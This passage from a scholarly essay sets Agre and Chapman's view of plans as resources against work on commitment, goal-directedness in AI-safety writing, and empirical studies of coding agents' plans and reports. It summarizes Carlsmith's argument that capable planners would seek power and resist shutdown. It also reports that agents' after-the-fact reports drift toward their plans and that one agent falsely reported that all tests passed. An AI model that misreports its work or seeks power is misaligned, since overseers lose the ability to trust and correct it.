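People can also make sense of an instruction without sharing any understanding with the person who gave it. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counselor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counselor answered at random, but the students still found sensible advice in the answers. The game players had a better check than these students because if a listener misread an instruction, her partner could see the mistake on the screen and object.

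### Sonja

Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, described Sonja, a program that could take instructions like these. Sonja plays a video game called Amazon, moving a woman warrior around a dungeon full of monsters and useful objects. It can play on its own at the level of a competent beginner, but when several actions look reasonable, it can't always determine which to choose, and a human advisor can help.

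In Chapman's example, the warrior is standing outside a room, with one amulet right next to her and two more inside. The advisor tells Sonja to go in and get the amulet. Sonja searches the scene and rejects the nearest amulet, because getting it wouldn't involve going in. It chooses one of the two inside and heads for the doorway. A ghost is in the way, so Sonja kills it with throwing stars, then starts attacking a demon that is also blocking the door.

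Now the advisor tells Sonja to use a knife. In this game a knife can open a locked door or kill a monster, but it works only once. Sonja sees no locked doors, so it throws the knife at the demon. This kills the demon at once, where throwing stars would have taken three hits. Sonja carries out this instruction while still working on the earlier one. If it has no knife, it can complain that it doesn't have one.

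Sonja shows that a machine can use instructions without treating them as a program. Sonja is itself a program, but this doesn't count against Agre and Chapman, whose argument was about the relation between a plan and its user. The advisor's words don't specify Sonja's movements as lines of code would. As Chapman explained, Sonja may have to interleave getting the amulet with almost anything else it can do, so the instruction can't work like a subroutine call.

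Sonja implements much of what Agre and Chapman had said about indexicality, since it works out what "the amulet" refers to by looking at the scene and taking its current and projected activities into account. Chapman, however, supplied the shared understanding. He modeled Sonja's visual search on human vision partly because he thought an advisor and a player need to see the game in similar ways to communicate.

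These instructions were also much simpler than most plans. Agre and Chapman had said that using a plan is harder than responding to a remark during a game, because plans are usually longer and more complicated. Nothing in the example resembles the subway directions, where the walker has to keep track of which part applies next. Sonja also took its advice from someone else, so it couldn't show whether people use their own plans the same way.

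### Your own plan and someone else's

Agre and Chapman ended the memo with three proposals:

1. People's ability to make and use plans grows out of their experience of using language with others in shared activities.
2. Using your own plan is much like using a plan that someone else has given you.
3. Using a plan depends on innumerable assumptions that the participants share about the world and the changing situation.

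The subway walk and the game tapes give some support to the claim about shared assumptions. Agre and Chapman relied mostly on other researchers' work for the claim about how people learn to plan. The comparison between your own plans and other people's matters most to the theory, because without it the theory would cover only instructions and not the plans people make in their heads.

The comparison has some merit. Suppose you decide in the morning to take the first right after the hill. When you get there, you still have to work out whether a driveway counts. Agre thought that words you say to yourself need interpreting just as written ones do. You have some advantages with your own plan, because you probably remember why you chose each step and what you meant by it. But you couldn't foresee the fence any better than a friend could.

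Some defenders of planning agreed that people have to fill in their plans as they go. The philosopher Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, gave the example of going to the kitchen to make espresso. He doesn't plan where to put his feet, and he decides whether to grind the beans or add the water first only when he is at the machine. Pollock still thought that making and executing plans is the essence of rational agency, but he didn't think that executing a plan is like running a computer program.

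The more serious difference is that your own plan commits you to something. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguished the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes she merely knows about. The subway directions are a recipe in this sense, because you can know them without intending to go to the station. Once you have adopted a plan, though, you have decided what to do. You can reason on the assumption that you will do it, and you need to find the means.

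Suppose you decide to buy a book after lunch. Your plan can be partial, leaving open which route to take and how to pay. But if you also plan to pay in cash, you can't consistently plan to spend all your cash at lunch. Bratman and colleagues thought that this constraint makes plans useful to an agent with limited time to think, because it can ignore most options that conflict with what it has already decided. They called the part of the mind that does this a filter, and gave it an override so that a sufficiently important problem or opportunity can make the agent reconsider. An agent gets little benefit from planning if it reconsiders too easily, but misses things that matter if it reconsiders too rarely.

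Martha Pollack, the computer scientist among the three, argued for filtering again in *The Uses of Plans* (1992). By then other researchers had tested the strategy in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found filtering effective.

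In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a modest but statistically significant margin at nine of the 11 rates.

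The advantage was greatest at intermediate rates of change. In a slow world, the agents usually had time to consider every option. As the world sped up, time spent thinking did more harm and filtering prevented more of that harm, but missed opportunities also became more harmful. In the fastest world, both agents did badly.

This seems to count against Agre and Chapman's view that people continually redecide what to do. The least committed agent in Tileworld did something similar, stopping to weigh up every change it noticed, and it generally did worse. But Agre and Chapman have a good reply, which is that the experiment measured how much slow deliberation hurts performance. Agre's own program and Pengi could reconsider constantly because doing so took them little time. They could add that they never denied that people stick to their plans. Their claim was about how people work out what a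 plan requires, which a committed agent also has to do.

The reply works well for a game where everything relevant is on the screen, but less well for deciding whether to skip a meeting, which depends on things you can't see, such as what other people have arranged around it. Saving time also may not be the only reason to stick to a plan. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argued that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why plans should be consistent and stable. He thought the rest of the explanation is that consistency and stability are part of governing your own life over time. If so, even an agent that could reconsider everything without using any time or effort would have some reason to keep to its plans.

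Agre and Chapman's second proposal is therefore right about interpretation but leaves out commitment. They were also wrong to treat plans as equal to other resources, such as a string around your finger. You may need to interpret your own plan as much as a friend's directions, but you can ignore the directions without changing your mind about anything.

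## Goals without plans: agency, goal-directedness and AI agents that write plans

Agre and Chapman thought that agents in general can pursue goals "without using plans at all". Their example was Pengi, whose activity they described as directed toward concrete goals, such as killing certain bees, avoiding others and ultimately winning the game.

Whether Pengi has these goals depends on what it means to have one. An agent might behave as if it had a goal, so that you can predict its actions by assuming it has one. It might also contain something that represents the outcome it is trying to bring about. Or it might make a plan for reaching the goal and execute it. A person planning a trip does all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

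Pengi doesn't execute a plan, but it behaves as if it wanted to kill bees, since it keeps finding ways to hit them as the maze changes. It is harder to say whether it represents a goal. The name the-bee-I-am-chasing refers to one of Pengi's own projects, so Pengi's representation of the bee contains a trace of a goal. But the name stands for the bee, not for the outcome of killing it, and Agre and Chapman describe nothing in Pengi that stands for winning. They say that by the time of the final kick, Pengi doesn't need the idea that the kick belongs to a larger pattern. The goal of Blockhead, the stacking program Chapman wrote later, is represented outside the program, by the stack on the table that it has to copy.

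Writers on AI safety have asked similar questions because they worry that an AI with the wrong goal might seek power or resist being shut down. No AI-safety text seems to cite Agre and Chapman's paper, so the connection is a shared subject rather than influence. The paper appears as further reading beside Suchman's work in the anthology *The New Media Reader*.

### What Carlsmith means by planning

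In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) uses "agentic planning" to mean making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. He relies on this concept to argue that a sufficiently capable planner would tend to seek power, because power helps with a wide range of objectives.

Carlsmith's standard is much looser than the plan-as-program view, even though the word "executing" suggests that view. One of his main examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He knows that people dispute whether humans really choose actions by consulting a model of the world and rating the outcomes, but he only requires them to do something close enough for that description to predict their behavior. He doesn't require any particular algorithm or form of representation, let alone a smart planner with a dumb executive,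 so someone who improvises most of the walk to the subway could still meet his standard.

Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as a planner, but not thermostats or forest fires. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it carries out flexible strategies over long periods but may not represent their long-term consequences. Pengi probably falls short, because it doesn't simulate the results of its actions. Finding if-then rules inside it wouldn't settle the question, though, because, as Carlsmith points out, all complex thinking consists of simple steps.

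He also excludes systems that merely write plans. A language model that produces an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it generates the plan in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives. So a written plan doesn't prove that its author has the goal described in it.

An agent that carries out no plan may still have a goal. Abandoning a plan can even be evidence of a goal. If a walker avoids a slushy street and still gets to the station, her detour suggests that she cared about reaching the station and not just about following the directions. By contrast, if McDermott's military robot went looking for another way across the river after the enemy's road was already unusable, it would be sticking to its plan but no longer pursuing its goal.

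### How could anyone tell?

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) imagined two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up every position in a giant table. They play identically. But if you reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone. Shah suggested that when we call an agent goal-directed, we are predicting that in new situations it will do whatever best achieves its goal.

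Searching over possible actions isn't the same as being goal-directed. Shah noted that a program could search for actions whose names begin with A, which wouldn't really count as a goal, and that humans are often goal-directed without a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions. He also admitted he didn't know how to exclude trivial goals, such as following one particular policy.

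Pengi partly passes this test. It copes when bees move or cubes end up in unexpected places, but if the rules changed so that killing a bee lost the game, it would presumably go on killing bees. "Killing bees" therefore describes its goal better than "winning" does. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that making a lookup table involves a goal, even if the finished table has none. Likewise, the goal of winning at Pengo may have belonged to Pengi's designers, who wired in the moves that tend to lead to a win.

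Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, put more weight on obstacles. He said that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, a behaviorist definition that makes no claim about its internal states. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argued that succeeding at long tasks in a surprising world is more or less the same as wanting in this sense, because an agent diverted by every obstacle would rarely finish. He added that an AI needn't want what its makers trained it to pursue.

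On this account, an improviser is a better candidate for wanting something than a mechanical executive, which gives up at the first serious obstacle.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Soares was switching between two meanings of "want". A language model asked how to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles, but you can make it pursue something else by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test so easily. Another commenter replied that the definition of wanting shouldn't include whether people can control what an AI wants. That seems right, but it means less follows from Soares's argument, because even if success at long tasks requires wanting something, the AI might only want whatever its user has just asked for.

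Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubted that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticized a formal measure on which an agent is goal-directed to the extent that you can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing for some outcome. Their running example is a mouse in a maze. If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so you can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

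They thought technical problems like these were fixable, and that specifying the goal was a bigger problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The calculations also become intractable when there are two mice and each has to allow for what the other will do.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside an agent doesn't help much in identifying its goal. Different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, and a mouse might learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

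This experiment is weak evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard tried two kinds of classifier but acknowledged that the fault might lie with the classifier. Failing to read goals from raw weights also doesn't show that nobody could read them from a network's activity as it runs. The argument about specifying goals is stronger, but changing the situation can often narrow down the possible goals. If you replace the cheese with bread and the mouse eats it just as eagerly, it probably wasn't after cheese in particular. There may be no complete answer to what the mouse wants, but some answers predict its behavior much better than others. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them.

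### Agents that write down their plans

Unlike Pengi, modern coding agents can tell people what they are about to do. These agents are language models that read files, edit them and run commands for a programmer, and they often state a plan before they act and write a report afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses these records to study Suchman's idea that plans are resources for action. The paper cites her work and Vera and Simon's, but not Agre and Chapman's. Its data came from 5,851 sessions with real developers, in which the agents took 355,942 recorded actions.

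They sorted both the planned steps and the actions into six types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. If P is the plan and L is the log of what the agent did, the divergence between them is:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here |P| is the number of steps in the plan, and LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, even with other steps in between. Suppose the plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and the log is READ, EXECUTE, WRITE. The longest common subsequence has two steps, either READ and WRITE or READ and EXECUTE. The divergence is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, although the agent did everything it had planned. Extra actions don't raise the score, so an agent that completes its plan in order scores zero even if it does fifty other things along the way.

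Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan that the researchers could recover. In these sessions, the mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Divergence didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took this to mean there was no effect, though the interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Developers may also change code for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes, or fail to notice the mistakes.

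Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found these results consistent with Suchman's view. But their formula measures literal compliance, which by itself can't distinguish the plan-as-program view from the plan-as-communication view. A player who was told "Turn left!" but turned right, because that was obviously what her partner meant, would be scored as diverging. An agent that had lost track of its task could get the same score. Close compliance doesn't distinguish the two views either, because a sensible interpreter and a mechanical executive may do the same thing when nothing unexpected happens. The categories are also so broad that an agent could plan to edit one file, edit a different one, and still count as following its plan.

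Alternatively, a language model can judge whether an agent's actions follow its plan or a later revision of it, as in the evaluation framework *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). That leaves more room for interpretation, but the judge has to be reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported the claims in agents' reports, and also judged 99 of those claims by hand. They found support for 36% of the 99, while the model accepted 67%. Because agreement beyond chance was very low (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect), they drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. One agent had reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files.

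The method for extracting plans from the agents' writing passed its check, but 33 of the 171 sampled steps weren't in the text, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been part of a plan. The researchers combined agents' task lists with their plans in ordinary prose, but the two overlapped very little, so using only one kind might have given quite different numbers. All the sessions involved coding, and 82.9% used Claude Code. The model that extracted the plans came from the same family as most of the agents.

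### Reports that drift toward the plan

The agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. This share was slightly lower, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed the code. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether each report was closer to the plan or to the log. They calculated the share of the report's steps that matched the plan in order, then subtracted the share that matched the log. Suppose the agent in the earlier example reports that it read, wrote and executed, in that order. All three steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the result is 1/3 in favor of the plan.

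Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median result was zero. But reports resembled the plan more as the agent's actions departed from it, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because when divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. When the plan and log differ, reports don't have to match the plan better, but in the sessions with the most divergence they typically did.

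This resembles Suchman's claim that people use plans to explain their actions afterwards. It doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training might favor coherent stories, or that agents might base their summaries on the plan, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does the plan make any difference?

Comparing a plan with a log can't show that the plan influenced the agent, which might have done the same things without it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested for this influence by changing the plan. They analyzed 21,120 attempts to fix software problems, across four language models and eight settings. The agents received the plan in their instructions, while those in the other study wrote their own. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it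 and check the patch.

All four models solved fewer problems when the researchers removed the plan, but they still tried to fix the bugs and often followed part of the standard procedure. Removing the plan didn't remove the goal, which was still in the instructions. The models may also have learned the procedure in training, or planned without writing anything down.

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, but its success rate dropped especially sharply without the plan. This fits the idea that a plan can help an agent that doesn't follow it faithfully, although partial compliance might explain some of the benefit. Successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones for only two of the four models. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch the code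 before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced it first.

Other results show that agents can rely too much on a plan. Leaving a step out of the plan could do more harm than having no plan, though some of the harm came from DeepSeek-R1 producing commands in the wrong format. In 31 cases across the four models, an agent consistently solved a problem only without the plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, agents following the standard plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing their patches, trying in vain to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug, though Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the solutions in training.
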